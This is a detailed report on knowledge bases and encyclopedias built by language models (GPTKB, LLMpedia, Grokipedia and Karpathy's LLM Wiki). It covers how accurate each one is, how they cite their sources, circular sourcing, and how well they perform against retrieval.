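It is fairer to compare version 1's 31% with version 2.0's 80%, since neither judge saw a description. The improvement is still large, although the judges, search methods and store sizes differ.

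The judges also miss true facts. Giordano and Razniewski (2026), in *Beyond Questions*, tested a similar checking method on triples taken from Wikipedia articles, with those articles included in the evidence. The judge confirmed 91.5% of the triples, and 2.2% after the researchers replaced the objects with wrong ones. A store with no errors would therefore have scored about 92% on that check, close to version 2.0's score on its own check.

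### How many triples are false

In the human check of version 2.0, 4 triples out of 200 were false. Taken at face value, 2% of 38.4 million is about 770,000 false triples. With only four cases to go on, the true rate could be quite different. A standard way to calculate the range, the Wilson interval, is

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where p is the observed share (0.02), n is the sample size (200) and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. This gives 0.8% to 5.0%, or roughly 300,000 to 1.9 million false triples.

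The interval covers only random sampling error, and the choice of judge affects the estimate more. The judging model's rate of 0.5% would mean about 190,000 false triples, and its rate of 7.7% without descriptions about 3 million.

The same calculation gives an interval of 90.4% to 96.9% for 189 true triples out of 200, so version 2.0 may or may not reach the 95% that Hogan and colleagues expect of the best graphs. One of GPTKB's own researchers judged the 200 triples. A second researcher judged 100 of them, agreed with the first on 90 and marked 90% as true.

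Errors in GPTKB are probably more common among entities that are missing from Wikidata. These entities could make GPTKB worth having, because they add to what volunteers have already collected. They made up 36.8% of a random sample of 1,000 entities, which suggests about 590,000 in the whole store. Hu and colleagues found no evidence for 4.6% of them, compared with 2.0% of entities overall, so about 27,000 of the 590,000 may be invented.

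Absence from Wikidata is also a weak measure of an entity's value. Of the missing entities, 62.5% occur only once in GPTKB. The missing entities in version 1 included duplicates under unusual names and things that do not exist, so a falling share of new entities may be a sign of progress.

### Fewer facts or more errors

Before the main run, Hu and colleagues asked three models for facts about 100 randomly chosen entities and checked samples of the triples by hand, without descriptions. The last column is the product of the other two, so it is only a rough guide.

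| Model | Median triples per entity | Share true | True triples per entity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 47 | 83.5% | about 39 |
| GPT-5-mini | 33 | 70.5% | about 23 |
| GPT-5-nano | 8 | 86.5% | about 7 |

GPT-5-nano, the smallest model, had the highest share of true triples because it stated few, presumably the ones it was most likely to get right. Its lead over GPT-5.1 is only three points, which could be chance in a sample of this size. Hu and colleagues chose GPT-5.1 because it gave nearly six times as many triples, which makes sense for a store meant to be broad. But for a system that has other sources, eight facts with one error may be more useful than 47 with eight errors.

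GPT-5-mini stated fewer facts than GPT-5.1, yet was less accurate. Giordano and Razniewski ran GPTKB's prompt on 20 models in September and October 2026 and found that prompt changes meant to trade coverage for accuracy had little effect. Requiring the models to follow a fixed schema raised accuracy considerably, but the models then stated fewer of the facts in the reference texts.

The model can also check its own answers. Parović, Li and Du (2025), in *Generating Domain-Specific Knowledge Graphs from Large Language Models*, tried this at Huawei with graphs of books and landmarks. After the model listed more books by an author, for example, it wrote a question about each title, answered the questions separately and then revised the list.

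For the books graph made with Llama 3.1, the self-check cut the number of entities from about 53,000 to 26,000 and raised the share that matched an entry in Wikidata from 42.5% to 52.4%. The checked graph had about 18,000 fewer entities without a match, but also about 8,700 fewer with one. The check took around 40 seconds, compared with 2.5 seconds for the request that produced the list.

### Errors grow as the extraction proceeds

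Parović and colleagues also tracked how accuracy changed as their program ran. The program starts with well-known examples, such as 20 pairs of authors and books. It then alternates between filling in details, such as publisher and genre, and asking for ten more titles like those it has.

After the first round, the books graph had 309 entities, and over 90% of the books and authors matched Wikidata. After the fourth round, it had 26,466 entities, and the match rate across all types had fallen to 52.4%. The landmarks graph ended with a match rate of 43.2%.

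Part of the cause is that each round reaches more obscure things, on which models are less accurate, as Sun and colleagues found in *Head-to-Tail*. The procedure makes this worse, because asking for ten more books by someone who wrote only one encourages the model to make some up, and an invented book can then become the starting point for further requests.

But the match with Wikidata exaggerates the decline. Parović and colleagues checked by hand 180 facts from the last round that had failed to match. They found that 77 were wrong, 38 were right but missing from Wikidata, and 65 were right but worded differently. For instance, the program rejected "J.D. Salinger" as the author of *The Catcher in the Rye* because Wikidata has a space between the initials.

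About 59% of the facts in the books graph matched. If 43% of the others were wrong, as in the hand check, the error rate would be around 17%. This rough figure is probably too low, because the comparison covered only books listed in Wikidata and so left out any the model had invented.

The decline was gentler in GPTKB's first version. The share of entities with evidence on the web fell with each round and settled at about 70% by the tenth. By then, just over 20% of the entities were in Wikidata.

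### Running the extraction again

A language model may answer the same question differently each time. Hu and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini for facts about Vannevar Bush 100 times. Fifty-two answers contained about 21 triples each, and another 32 contained about 38 each. Ten were unusable. Among the shorter answers, two typically shared about two thirds of their triples, counting only identical wording.

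In *Foundations of LLM Knowledge Materialization*, Giordano and Razniewski (2025) tested how this affects a whole store by building small ones on ancient Babylon, the sitcom *The Big Bang Theory* and the German share index DAX 40. They ran each extraction ten times with GPT-4.1-mini and identical settings.

The Babylon store's size hardly changed between runs, at about 1,670 entities, give or take 200, but its contents changed much more. Giordano and Razniewski compared runs by dividing the number of names that two runs share by the number of distinct names across both. For example, if one run gives Hammurabi, Marduk Temple and Nebuchadnezzar and another gives Hammurabi and Temple of Marduk, they share one name out of four, a score of 0.25.

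For Babylon, the average was 0.33, so about half of the names in one run appeared in another. Counting near-identical meanings as matches raised the share to 58%. The share was 72% for the best-documented quarter of the entities and 49% for those not in Wikidata. The obscure entities for which someone might want such a store are therefore the most likely to be missing from the next edition.

Starting from a different seed made no noticeable difference, so the choice of Vannevar Bush probably did not matter much. The prompt language mattered more. Only 22% of entities matched across ten languages, and the runs in Italian, German and French had not finished after four days. In those three languages the model kept producing variants of names it had already given, such as "government of Elam" and then "government of Elam during the Babylonian period".

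Some models did not finish even in English. In four days, Llama 4 Scout produced 440,000 entities on ancient Babylon, including Iraq's central bank, which was founded in 1947. None of the large GPTKB runs reached a natural end either, so their size depends on when the researchers stopped them and does not measure how much the model has stored.

Keeping only what several runs agree on makes the results more reproducible. Giordano and Razniewski kept the entities common to three runs, did the same for three other runs, and found a 75% match between the two results. This tripled the fees and left about 640 entities instead of 1,670.

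Agreement between runs does not show that an answer is correct, and this study did not measure accuracy. A model may give the same wrong date in every run, and different models may make the same mistakes. The website for version 1.5 shows two models side by side on the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever, and both give a wrong birth date.

### A record of what a model states

Hu and colleagues write that "belief base" would be as good a name as "knowledge base" for the first version of GPTKB, because it contains false and inconsistent statements. They call version 2.0 an approximation of a model's factual beliefs, and they do not present GPTKB as a reference work. The project's term for such a store is "epistemic twin", meaning a readable counterpart to the facts in a model's weights.

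The most convincing use of a database extracted from a language model is to study the model. In *Auditing a KB Elicitation of Frontier LLM Knowledge*, Ghosh, Giordano and colleagues (2025) asked ChatGPT how many people it knew and got an evasive answer, while GPTKB 1.5 contains 1.2 million people. They also asked whether ChatGPT knew more men or women, and it answered men, but the GPTKB 1.5 entries with a stated gender include 1.16 women for every man.

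Even that count needs careful interpretation, since version 1.5 states a gender for only about 22% of people. In version 1, the triples about gender covered nearly twice as many women as men, although first names suggested that most people were men. GPT-4o-mini was apparently more likely to state gender for women. Version 2.0 lists about 70,000 men and 34,000 women. A database like GPTKB records what a model states when prompted in one way, which may differ from what the model has stored.

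In *GPTKB Studio*, Giordano, Hu and Razniewski (2026) present a tool that lets anyone build such a store on a chosen topic from almost any model. They repeat a proposal that developers should publish an epistemic twin with each model to help with auditing. Their largest example, on Germany, took 6.3 days to build and has 223,000 triples. In a small test of 61 decisions to merge a name into an existing entity, 78% were correct, well below the figures for version 2.0. They stress that the tool does not guarantee correct triples and is meant to capture a model's false beliefs as well as its true ones.

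GPTKB has a more basic weakness as a source of facts for other systems: no triple has a reference. Hu and colleagues list this first among its limitations. The website does record how entities entered the store. For Budapest (E13406), a reader can follow the chain of triples from Vannevar Bush to the city and see how the pipeline told it apart from similar names. But this history offers no evidence for what the store states about Budapest, and nobody can trace those statements to the texts that GPT-5.1 learned them from.

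A system built on GPT-5.1 would therefore gain little by checking its answers against GPTKB 2.0, because a match would show only that the same model had given the same answer twice. The database would still be useful for questions that require counting or combining millions of facts, which a model cannot do reliably in one answer.

Version 2.0 also stops where GPT-5.1's training data end. Updating it would require running the extraction again with a newer model, and the last run took 70 days and cost 7,000 dollars. Judging by the Babylon experiments, the new edition would differ from the old one even on many facts that had not changed.

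An editor can delete a false triple, but the next extraction would start from a model's weights again and might bring the error back. To prevent this, GPTKB would need a counterpart to Wikidata's deprecated claims, and people to maintain it.

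## LLMpedia and Grokipedia, encyclopedias written by models

People usually read articles rather than triples, and so do the AI systems that search the web for evidence. Two projects have used language models to write whole encyclopedias. LLMpedia, like GPTKB, comes from TU Dresden. Models wrote its 1.3 million articles from their weights alone, and the researchers have published the prompts and the results of checking about 20,000 claims. Grokipedia, from Elon Musk's AI company xAI, had more than 6 million articles by August 2026. xAI has disclosed little about how it makes them, so most of what outsiders know comes from audits of the finished pages.

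### Writing an encyclopedia from weights

Saeed and Razniewski (2026), in *LLMpedia*, adapted GPTKB's recursive extraction to produce articles instead of triples.

1. The model receives a subject, starting with Vannevar Bush, and proposes six or seven section headings to suit it.
2. It writes an article under those headings, without any search, and marks names as links in the way Wikipedia does.
3. A program merges different spellings of a name, such as "U.S." and "US". The model then discards links too general to deserve an article, such as "engineer".
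4. The program merges names for the same thing, such as "Deutschland" and "Germany", after a model has compared the openings of their articles.
5. Each surviving name becomes a subject in turn, as in GPTKB.

GPT-5-mini wrote 1,008,947 articles in this way for about $3,500. They contained 70 million links, of which about 1.5% led to a new subject. Two open models, Llama 3.3 and one from DeepSeek, each wrote about 120,000 articles from the same starting point. The rest of the 1.3 million articles come from smaller runs on set topics.

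Like the first version of GPTKB, the method merges different things that share a name. If Dresden in Germany and Dresden in Maine both appear as just "Dresden", step 3 merges them into one subject before any model compares them.

### How a claim gets its verdict

Saeed and Razniewski checked a sample of 2,010 subjects because checking every article would have cost too much. They used GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model, as the judge.

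1. The judge splits an article into atomic claims, up to ten of them. Each names the subject and states one thing about it, and the judge skips opinions and hedged remarks.
2. A program fetches evidence, using only the subject's name as its search term. In one version of the check, the evidence is the subject's Wikipedia article. In the other, it is up to three pages from 133 vetted websites, including government sites, academic publishers and news agencies, with Wikipedia and its copies blocked.
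3. The judge compares each claim with the evidence and labels it supported, refuted or insufficient. "Insufficient" is their label for an unverifiable claim.

Searching by name alone matters because a search for the claim's wording would favour pages that repeat the claim, even if it is wrong.

Two formulas turn the labels into scores. With S supported claims, R refuted claims and N claims in total:

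precision = S / (S + R)

true rate = S / N

*LLMPEDIA* (Saeed and Razniewski, 2026), a companion paper about the website, reports the verdicts for GPT-5-mini's article on the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics. Of the article's ten claims, Wikipedia supported four and refuted none, and the other six were unverifiable. Precision is therefore 4 / (4 + 0), or 100%, and the true rate is 4 / 10, or 40%. If Wikipedia had refuted one of the six, precision would have dropped to 4 / 5, or 80%, while the true rate stayed at 40%.

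The vetted websites then supported five of the six unverifiable claims in the unchanged article. If support from either source counts, the true rate is 9 / 10, or 90%.

### What the check found

The table gives average scores for GPT-5-mini's articles. They cover only the subjects for which the program found evidence.

| Articles sampled | Evidence | Subjects with evidence | Supported | Refuted | Unverifiable |
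|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One link from Vannevar Bush | Wikipedia | 10 of 10 | 94.0% | 2.0% | 4.0% |
| Six links from Vannevar Bush | Wikipedia | 102 of 200 | 56.0% | 1.0% | 43.0% |
| Random | Wikipedia | 567 of 1,000 | 68.4% | 1.2% | 30.5% |
| Random | Vetted websites | 779 of 1,000 | 56.5% | 0.7% | 42.8% |
| Subjects not in Wikipedia | Vetted websites | 311 of 433 | 57.6% | 0.6% | 41.8% |

The last row makes the model look a little better than it should, because it leaves out 122 of the 433 subjects missing from Wikipedia, for which the program found no usable page. If every claim about those 122 subjects counts as unverifiable, the share of claims judged true in that row falls from 57.6% to about 41%.

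Saeed and Razniewski point out that 68.4% is more than 21 points below GPT-5-mini's score on MMLU, a well-known multiple-choice test, and conclude that such tests overstate how reliable a model is when it writes at length. They may be right, but the two numbers measure different things, because every MMLU question has an answer in the key, while a true claim in LLMpedia gets no credit if the Wikipedia article doesn't mention it.

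A person rechecked 99 of the verdicts based on Wikipedia and 30 of those based on the vetted websites, and agreed with roughly nine in ten of the "supported" and "insufficient" labels. So the judge applies the labels reasonably well, though this doesn't settle how to interpret "insufficient".

### Whose fault an unverifiable claim is

Saeed and Razniewski attribute the unverifiable claims mostly to gaps in the evidence. As the extraction moves from famous subjects to obscure ones, the share of unverifiable claims rises from 4% to 43%, while the share of subjects that Wikipedia covers falls from 100% to 51%. The share of refuted claims never exceeds 2%. They conclude that GPT-5-mini does not make more false claims about obscure subjects, and that the check lacks the evidence to confirm the true ones. The conference article fits this reading, since five of its six unverifiable claims had support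 elsewhere.

However, a steady 1% or 2% of refuted claims doesn't establish that the model stayed accurate, because Wikipedia can refute a claim only if it gives a competing value. If GPT-5-mini makes up a birthday for a minor politician whose Wikipedia article gives no birthday, the verdict is "insufficient", the same as for a correct birthday. Short articles about obscure people leave out most details, so checking against them catches few inventions, yet *Head-to-Tail* and the work on hallucination by Kalai and colleagues both suggest that models invent most about obscure people. The share of refuted claims could therefore stay steady even if the model guessed more and more. The companion paper is more careful and calls the "insufficient" claims "long-tail knowledge or plausible hallucination", because the evidence cannot show which they are.

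If the unverifiable claims about random subjects are as accurate as the ones that Wikipedia could settle, about 2% of all the claims are false. If half of the unverifiable claims are wrong, the figure is about 16%. Researching a few hundred of them by hand could narrow this range, but the audit did not include such a study.

A claim labeled unverifiable should not count as an error in a test of what a model knows. Such a claim is still of little use to a system that needs facts it can defend, even if it is true.

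### Three models and three encyclopedias

Of each model's first 120,000 subjects, 20,417 were shared by all three models, which is 7.3% of the subjects that any of them wrote about. Wikipedia supported 88.6% of GPT-5-mini's claims on shared subjects, compared with 78.6% in a sample from its own 120,000 subjects. Subjects that all three models chose are probably well documented.

Saeed and Razniewski take the small overlap as a sign that the models know about different things. This is probably partly true, but a subject can also be missing because the run ended before reaching it. Chance also affects which subjects appear, as it did in the repeated runs on ancient Babylon.

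They also told the models to write as a left-leaning, a conservative or a neutral author. On Dutch colonisation in Southeast Asia, the left-leaning articles used 5.6 more words such as "exploitation" and "plunder" per 1,000 than the conservative ones. Precision differed little, by at most 3.6 points between any two of the three versions. A claim-by-claim check can therefore give nearly the same score to two articles with opposite slants. This seriously limits its use for judging Grokipedia, because slant is Musk's main objection to Wikipedia and critics' main objection to Grokipedia.

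### What xAI set out to do

xAI launched Grokipedia on 27 October 2025 with about 885,000 articles. Musk had long described Wikipedia as biased to the left. He promised a "massive improvement" and called the project a necessary step towards xAI's goal of understanding the universe, according to Engadget's *X's Grokipedia is online after it briefly crashed out*. Jimmy Wales, who founded Wikipedia with Larry Sanger, called Musk's claims about it "factually incorrect".

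Musk said Grok, xAI's language model, would create Grokipedia by going through the million most popular Wikipedia articles to "add, modify, and delete". On a podcast quoted by PolitiFact, a fact-checking site, he said the model would research the rest of the internet, correct Wikipedia's mistakes and add "a lot more context". Readers cannot edit Grokipedia's articles, but they can suggest changes for Grok to review.

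Some early reviews were mixed. Sanger's review, *Grokipedia*, found the writing "OK" but repetitive, and traced several inaccuracies to Grok's uncritical use of bad sources. PolitiFact found that where Grokipedia's text differed from Wikipedia's, the new material was often unsourced, misleading, or not supported by the source it cited.

### How much comes from Wikipedia

For *What did Elon change?*, Triedman and Mantzarlis (2025) downloaded 883,858 Grokipedia articles, nearly the whole site, within three days of its launch. They split each article into overlapping passages, turned the passages into vectors and compared these with vectors from the Wikipedia article of the same title. Two vectors that point the same way have a similarity score of 1.

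About 56% of the Grokipedia articles carried a notice that xAI had adapted them from Wikipedia, and their vector similarity to Wikipedia averaged 0.90. The others averaged 0.77, which is weak evidence of copying because two texts on the same subject will have similar vectors anyway. LLMpedia's articles, which GPT-5-mini wrote without seeing Wikipedia's, also scored 0.77, though with a different vector model. Shared words are better evidence of copying. Saeed and Razniewski compared both encyclopedias with Wikipedia on 1,000 heavily edited subjects and got a word-based similarity of 0.49 for Grokipedia and 0.26 for LLMpedia.

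Some of the copying is certain. The article on India's Mejia Thermal Power Station reproduced Wikipedia's text without credit, including the grammatical error "Commissioned on 1996".

xAI has since rewritten much of the site. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia*, an audit of political slant from July 2026, describes version 0.2 as much less wordy than the version that earlier researchers studied. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) also sums up earlier work on slant, which found mostly left-leaning framing in both encyclopedias, with Grokipedia modestly but consistently to the right of Wikipedia.

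### What Grokipedia cites

Triedman and Mantzarlis also rated the sources, using a list in which Wikipedia's editors sort 880 websites by reliability. In *Epistemic Substitution*, Mehdizadeh, Khazaee and Hilbert (2026) sorted nearly 600,000 citations by the kind of institution behind them. The citations came from 1,000 pairs of articles on the subjects that Wikipedia's editors revise most.

| Measure | Audit | Wikipedia | Grokipedia |
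|---|---|---|---|
| Citations of "generally reliable" sites | Triedman and Mantzarlis | 12.7% | 7.7% |
| Citations of "generally unreliable" sites | Triedman and Mantzarlis | 2.9% | 5.4% |
| Articles citing a blacklisted site | Triedman and Mantzarlis | 0.6% | 5.5% |
| Citations per 1,000 words | Mehdizadeh and colleagues | 34.0 | 21.8 |
| Citations of news reports | Mehdizadeh and colleagues | 43.5% | 30.9% |
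| Citations of academic work | Mehdizadeh and colleagues | 26.6% | about 10% |

At launch, Grokipedia cited about twice as many sources as Wikipedia, so it had more citations of both good and bad sites. But a smaller share of its citations were to good sites, and the worst sources were concentrated in articles on sensitive subjects. Of 2,056 articles on topics that Wikipedia lists as controversial, 21.7% cited at least one blacklisted site. Across all its articles, Grokipedia cited Stormfront, a neo-Nazi forum, 42 times and the conspiracy site InfoWars 34 times, while Wikipedia cited neither.

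The list comes from Wikipedia's editors, whom Musk accuses of bias, and Triedman works part-time as a contractor for an arm of the Wikimedia Foundation, though he did this study independently. The researchers therefore repeated the comparison with scores that combine several outside ratings of news sites. Wikipedia still had the larger share of citations to well-rated sites, 27.4% against Grokipedia's 21.3%. Most citations in both encyclopedias go to sites that neither the list nor the scores cover.

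The two audits seem to disagree about academic sources because they measured them differently. Triedman and Mantzarlis counted websites, and found 19 academic sites among Grokipedia's 100 most-cited and only two among Wikipedia's. That method misses many of Wikipedia's academic citations, which are of books that editors cite with a link to Google Books or no link at all. Mehdizadeh and colleagues classified the cited work wherever the link led, and found that Wikipedia cites academic work far more than Grokipedia does.

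The study's categories describe types of source and do not rank their quality. A census report, for example, may be better evidence than a news story about it. Grokipedia's largest relative increase, however, was in posts and other material by private individuals, whose share of citations was 4.9 times that in Wikipedia. A language model sorted the citations, and people checked a small sample. The two human coders agreed on most clear cases but on only 30% of those where two models had disagreed, so the finer distinctions, such as news versus opinion, are uncertain.

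### How accurate the articles are

The closest thing to an accuracy test of Grokipedia is Saeed and Razniewski's comparison on the 1,000 heavily edited subjects. Wikipedia supported 79.1% of Grokipedia's claims and refuted 1.8%, compared with 86.0% and 0.8% for articles GPT-5-mini wrote from memory. When the claims were checked against the vetted websites instead, the gap in true rate shrank to about three points.

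Saeed and Razniewski were testing their own system, and the method may favour it. Anything that Grok added from elsewhere on the web is likely to be unverifiable on Wikipedia, even though the project was meant to add such material. Both shares of refuted claims are also low because a source can refute only what it covers.

Grokipedia looks much worse in one case where the checker knew all the facts. Bill Adair, who founded PolitiFact and teaches journalism at Duke University, read the articles about himself for *Elon Musk’s Grokipedia is littered with mistakes* (Adair, 2026). He found 32 errors in Grokipedia's 5,600-word article and none in Wikipedia's, which has about 700 words. Only seven of the errors looked like details that Grok had made up from nothing. A second Grokipedia article merged him with a baseball player and manager of the same name who died in 2002, and credited this combined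 person with a Pulitzer Prize and a season of 20 home runs. The same kind of error put two Munichs into one entry in GPTKB.

Adair's biography shows how much a check against Wikipedia could miss, because Wikipedia's 700-word article lacks most of the details in Grokipedia's, which is eight times as long. One biography isn't enough to estimate an error rate for Grokipedia's 6 million articles. Adair also credits Grokipedia with finding details in obscure parts of the web, and he notes that Wikipedia's article on him contains no criticism of his work.

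### Five months without an update

In principle, a model can keep an encyclopedia current much faster than volunteers can. In Grokipedia's first months, Grok typically accepted or rejected a reader's suggestion in about three minutes. It also proposed changes of its own. In a later sample of 34,519 pages, its automated accounts had submitted 57.8% of all edit requests.

Grokipedia then stopped reviewing suggested edits. DiResta and Robertson (2026), in *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn’t Tell Anyone*, found no decision on any suggestion in that sample after late April. About 13,000 suggestions were waiting for review. To check for unrecorded changes, they compared archived copies of about 480 pages from before and after 24 April and found that the text of every page was the same. In August, the SpaceX article still did not mention that the company had gone public in June,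 although several readers had suggested adding it.

The edit log was also unreliable. After a mass rewrite in March, it began to show many accepted suggestions as rejected, apparently because the passages readers had highlighted no longer existed. Nine launch-week corrections to the article on the actress Prunella Scales now appear as rejected, although the article seems to include them.

Grok resumed rechecking articles and processing suggestions in late September, according to CHIP Online's *Aylarca sessiz kalan Grokipedia yeniden uyandı* (2026). In November, Adair still found many articles out of date. Mehdizadeh and colleagues collected their articles in September, so some or all of the text they studied may date from April.

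Volunteers also neglect pages on Wikipedia and Wikidata, but they do not all stop editing at once. Grokipedia depends on one editor and one company, so when xAI switched off the editing process, or let it fail, nobody outside the company could fix even an obvious omission. DiResta and Robertson nonetheless describe many of the articles as thorough and well structured, and think an encyclopedia written with AI could work if people helped run it.

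### Chatbots that cite Grokipedia

Errors in Grokipedia can reach people who never visit it, because AI systems cite it. DiResta and Robertson refer to a March 2026 analysis by Ahrefs, a company that tracks web traffic and links, which found about 356,000 citations of Grokipedia in AI systems' answers, most of them in ChatGPT and Google's AI Mode. Wikipedia had about 25 million, or 70 times as many.

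Grokipedia's share is small, but it can be larger on narrow subjects with few other sources. The Guardian tested ChatGPT running on GPT-5.2, and Engadget's *Report reveals that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 model cites Grokipedia* describes the results. ChatGPT cited Grokipedia on the Iranian government's ties to a telephone company and on Richard Evans, a historian who had served as an expert witness.

OpenAI responded to such reports by saying that ChatGPT shows its sources, so users can judge them for themselves, according to *Ai chatbots citing grokipedia*, techyes' repost of an article from The Verge. The search company Perplexity said that accuracy was its main advantage but would not discuss Grokipedia. xAI did not reply to The Verge.

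Grokipedia is the most visible part of a wider shift toward AI-written sources. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) audited four AI search engines with questions about politics, health and the environment, and found that about 16% of the sources they cited were AI-generated. The audit did not measure whether those pages were accurate, and AI-written pages can be. But agreement between two sources is weaker evidence when models may have written them.

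### Circular sourcing

Circular sourcing is older than language models. Someone adds an unsupported claim to Wikipedia, a journalist copies it, and an editor then cites the newspaper as proof. The web comic xkcd named this "citogenesis". Triedman and Mantzarlis found a version of it in Grokipedia's article on Guy Verhofstadt, a former prime minister of Belgium. In this version, a single model can make the claim, repeat it, and cite the repetition as proof.

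1. A user of X, Musk's social network, asked Grok to "dig up some dirt" on Verhofstadt.
2. Grok wrote a long answer. It mentioned the aftermath of a food contamination scandal in 1999, and it ended with a warning that some of the material was speculative.
3. The conversation had a public web address.
4. Grokipedia's article repeats the point about the scandal in its opening section and cites the conversation as the source.

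The scandal was real, and the sentence may well be accurate. But the reference shows only that Grok had generated the claim before, and the article omits the warning about speculation. Triedman and Mantzarlis counted 1,050 links to shared Grok conversations in Grokipedia and 232 citations of Grok's own X account. These are a tiny share of Grokipedia's citations, but they matter because a chatbot that cites the article would add a fifth step, and its user would see what looks like an ordinary encyclopedia reference.

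Agreement between sources counts as confirmation only if the sources could have gone wrong separately. Suppose a chatbot recalls that a small museum opened in 1911, and Grokipedia and a travel site give the same year. Three writers who had each checked the museum's records would be unlikely to make the same mistake. But Grok may have guessed the year, the travel site may have used a chatbot that read Grokipedia, and the first chatbot's developers may have trained it on both pages. In that case all three sources repeat one guess, and finding more copies of it would not make the year more likely to be right.

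Copying through training data is the hardest kind to see because it leaves no reference, and it affects LLMpedia's own audit. Mehdizadeh and colleagues note that Wikipedia supplied about 3 billion tokens of the training text for GPT-3, and GPT-5-mini, a much later OpenAI model, almost certainly trained on it too. When Wikipedia supports a claim in LLMpedia, the model may be repeating the same article that the judge consults, so any mistake it repeated would pass as true. The second version of the check blocks Wikipedia and its copies, which makes the evidence more independent, but GPT-5-mini has probably trained on many of the vetted websites as well.

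Grokipedia can also influence Wikipedia. Mehdizadeh and colleagues summarise a study of 1.4 million Wikipedia biographies by Leung and Strumpf, which found that biographies of people with a Grokipedia article later received more edits, especially where the two articles differed most. Editors who notice a difference and check the original source will improve Wikipedia. But if some copy Grokipedia's version instead, Grokipedia will score higher in later audits that compare it with Wikipedia, because the two will agree more.

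A system can protect itself by following each reference back to a document that someone wrote from direct knowledge, such as a census or a court record, and counting those documents instead of the pages that cite them. It should use a model-written article only to find such documents. OpenAI replied that users can inspect the sources, but that covers only the pages ChatGPT cites directly. A user who clicked through from ChatGPT to the article on Verhofstadt would still have to open its seventh reference to find that the source was Grok.

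## The LLM Wiki, notes that a model writes and maintains from sources

In an LLM Wiki, a model writes notes on documents that a person has chosen, so anyone who doubts a note can open the document. The statements in GPTKB and LLMpedia come from a model's weights and have no source documents. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher and educator, published the idea of an LLM Wiki in April 2026 as *LLM Wiki* (Karpathy, 2026), a short text that readers can paste into an AI agent, which then builds the wiki with them.

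The design has three layers:

- The raw sources are the articles, papers and notes that the user collects. The model reads them but never changes them.
- The wiki is a folder of linked text files that only the model writes, with summaries, comparisons, and pages on people and concepts. An index lists every page with a one-line description, and a log records each change.
- The schema is a file of rules on how to organise the wiki and carry out each task. The user and the model revise it together.

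Karpathy thinks people abandon their own wikis because the upkeep grows faster than the benefit. Models do not get bored of updating links, so he thinks upkeep would take almost no effort. He compares the wiki to the Memex, a private store of linked documents that Vannevar Bush imagined in 1945. Bush, whose ideas were the starting point for GPTKB, did not say who would maintain the Memex.

### One document, from ingest to lint

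The model's three operations are adding a source (ingest), answering a question (query) and looking for faults (lint, a programmers' word for automatic checks). Karpathy leaves the details open, so the example below takes them from Nous Research's *Llm Wiki*, a set of rules that comes with the company's Hermes agent.

Suppose a user keeps a wiki on the history of their town. Its page on the local museum gives 1911 as the opening year, based on a guidebook published in 2024. The user now adds a May 1912 newspaper report of the opening ceremony.

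1. The user hands over the report. The model saves it among the raw sources with a checksum, a code that reveals any later change to the file.
2. The model reads the rules, the index and the recent log. It finds that the museum already has a page, so it doesn't create a second one.
3. It compares the report with the page and finds two opening years. The rules tell it to check the dates first, because newer sources generally replace older ones. If the conflict is genuine, it should record both years with their sources and mark the page as contested.
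4. It updates other pages that the report affects, such as the town's timeline, and then the index and the log. One source may change 5 to 15 pages.
5. The user asks how long after the railway arrived the museum opened. The model finds the two pages through the index. The railway came in 1890, so the answer is 21 or 22 years, and the model can save it as a new page.
6. During a lint, the model lists contradictions, outdated claims and pages that no other page links to. The contested museum page is on the list. The user opens both documents and decides on 1912.

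The date rule in step 3 suits facts that change, such as the name of the mayor, but it could go wrong here. The guidebook is the newer source, so a model that applied the rule mechanically would keep 1911 and might not mark any conflict, even though the newspaper is far better evidence.

Saved answers are another risk. If the user had asked about the railway before adding the newspaper, the wiki would contain a page with the answer 21 years. Someone would have to find and correct that page too, or the model might later treat it as evidence, which would be a small version of the circular sourcing in Grokipedia.

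Readers raised similar worries in the comments under Karpathy's text. One asked how to stop hallucinations from slowly becoming the wiki's "ground truth". Another described a version in which the model flags minor conflicts and continues, but stops the ingest at a serious one until the user resolves it. To save money, this user's lint checks only changed pages and the pages linked to them. The user concedes that two old pages can therefore contradict each other until someone runs a full check.

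### The claimed gain over retrieval

Karpathy writes that with ordinary retrieval, the model is "rediscovering knowledge from scratch on every question". If an answer depends on five documents, the model has to find and combine the right passages each time. With a wiki, the model combines the documents once, when they arrive, so the links between them and the warnings about conflicts are already in place when someone asks a question.

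AAIF's *Karpathy's LLM Wiki as Agent Memory* (2026) describes a program chair for several conferences who has an agent read event material and keep pages on speakers, sessions and trends. Trends are the sort of thing no single document states, so searching for passages would be a poor way to find them. Neither the chair nor Karpathy has compared the wiki with any other method, but several groups of researchers have.

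### Model-written wikis tested against retrieval

Cochran (2026), in *Single-Round Vector RAG vs an LLM-Compiled Wiki*, fixed his predictions and scoring rules before scoring began. Claude Opus 4.7 turned 24 research papers into a wiki and answered 13 questions by browsing it. The same model also answered the questions using passages retrieved from the papers in a single round. Two other models scored the answers without being told which method had produced them.

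| | Retrieval | Wiki |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens to prepare the 24 papers | 1.4 million | 905 million |
| Tokens per question | about 6,000 | about 127,000 |
| Average length of an answer | 385 words | 740 words |
| Cited claims that people judged supported | 78% | 78% or 86%, depending on the judge |

On the four questions that required combining papers, the wiki's answers scored 6.6 points higher than retrieval's on a ten-point scale for connecting findings. They scored only 1.6 points higher for organisation, less than Cochran had predicted. Retrieval did about as well as the wiki on three single-fact questions, although the two judging models agreed little about how closely any answer followed its sources.

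Cochran had also expected the wiki to be expensive to build but cheap to use. It was expensive to use as well, so it could never pay for itself. Most of the 905 million tokens were cheap re-reads of text the model had just seen, but even after he adjusted for that, building the wiki took about 100 times as many tokens.

Splitting each question into parts and searching for each one separately let the retrieval system close about 94% of its gap with the wiki in the scores for combining papers, while using fewer tokens than the wiki. The wiki's answers were also twice as long, which gave them more room to mention connections.

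The citation check has a gap that matters more for trust, because the human judges compared claims from retrieval with passages from the papers, but compared claims from the wiki with the wiki's own pages. If the model misread a paper when it wrote a page, an answer that repeated the mistake would pass. Cochran did not measure how faithful the pages are to the papers and names this as the main thing to test next. He first reported a large advantage for the wiki on citations, then traced it to a script that cut off the evidence for retrieval's claims after 1,500 characters.

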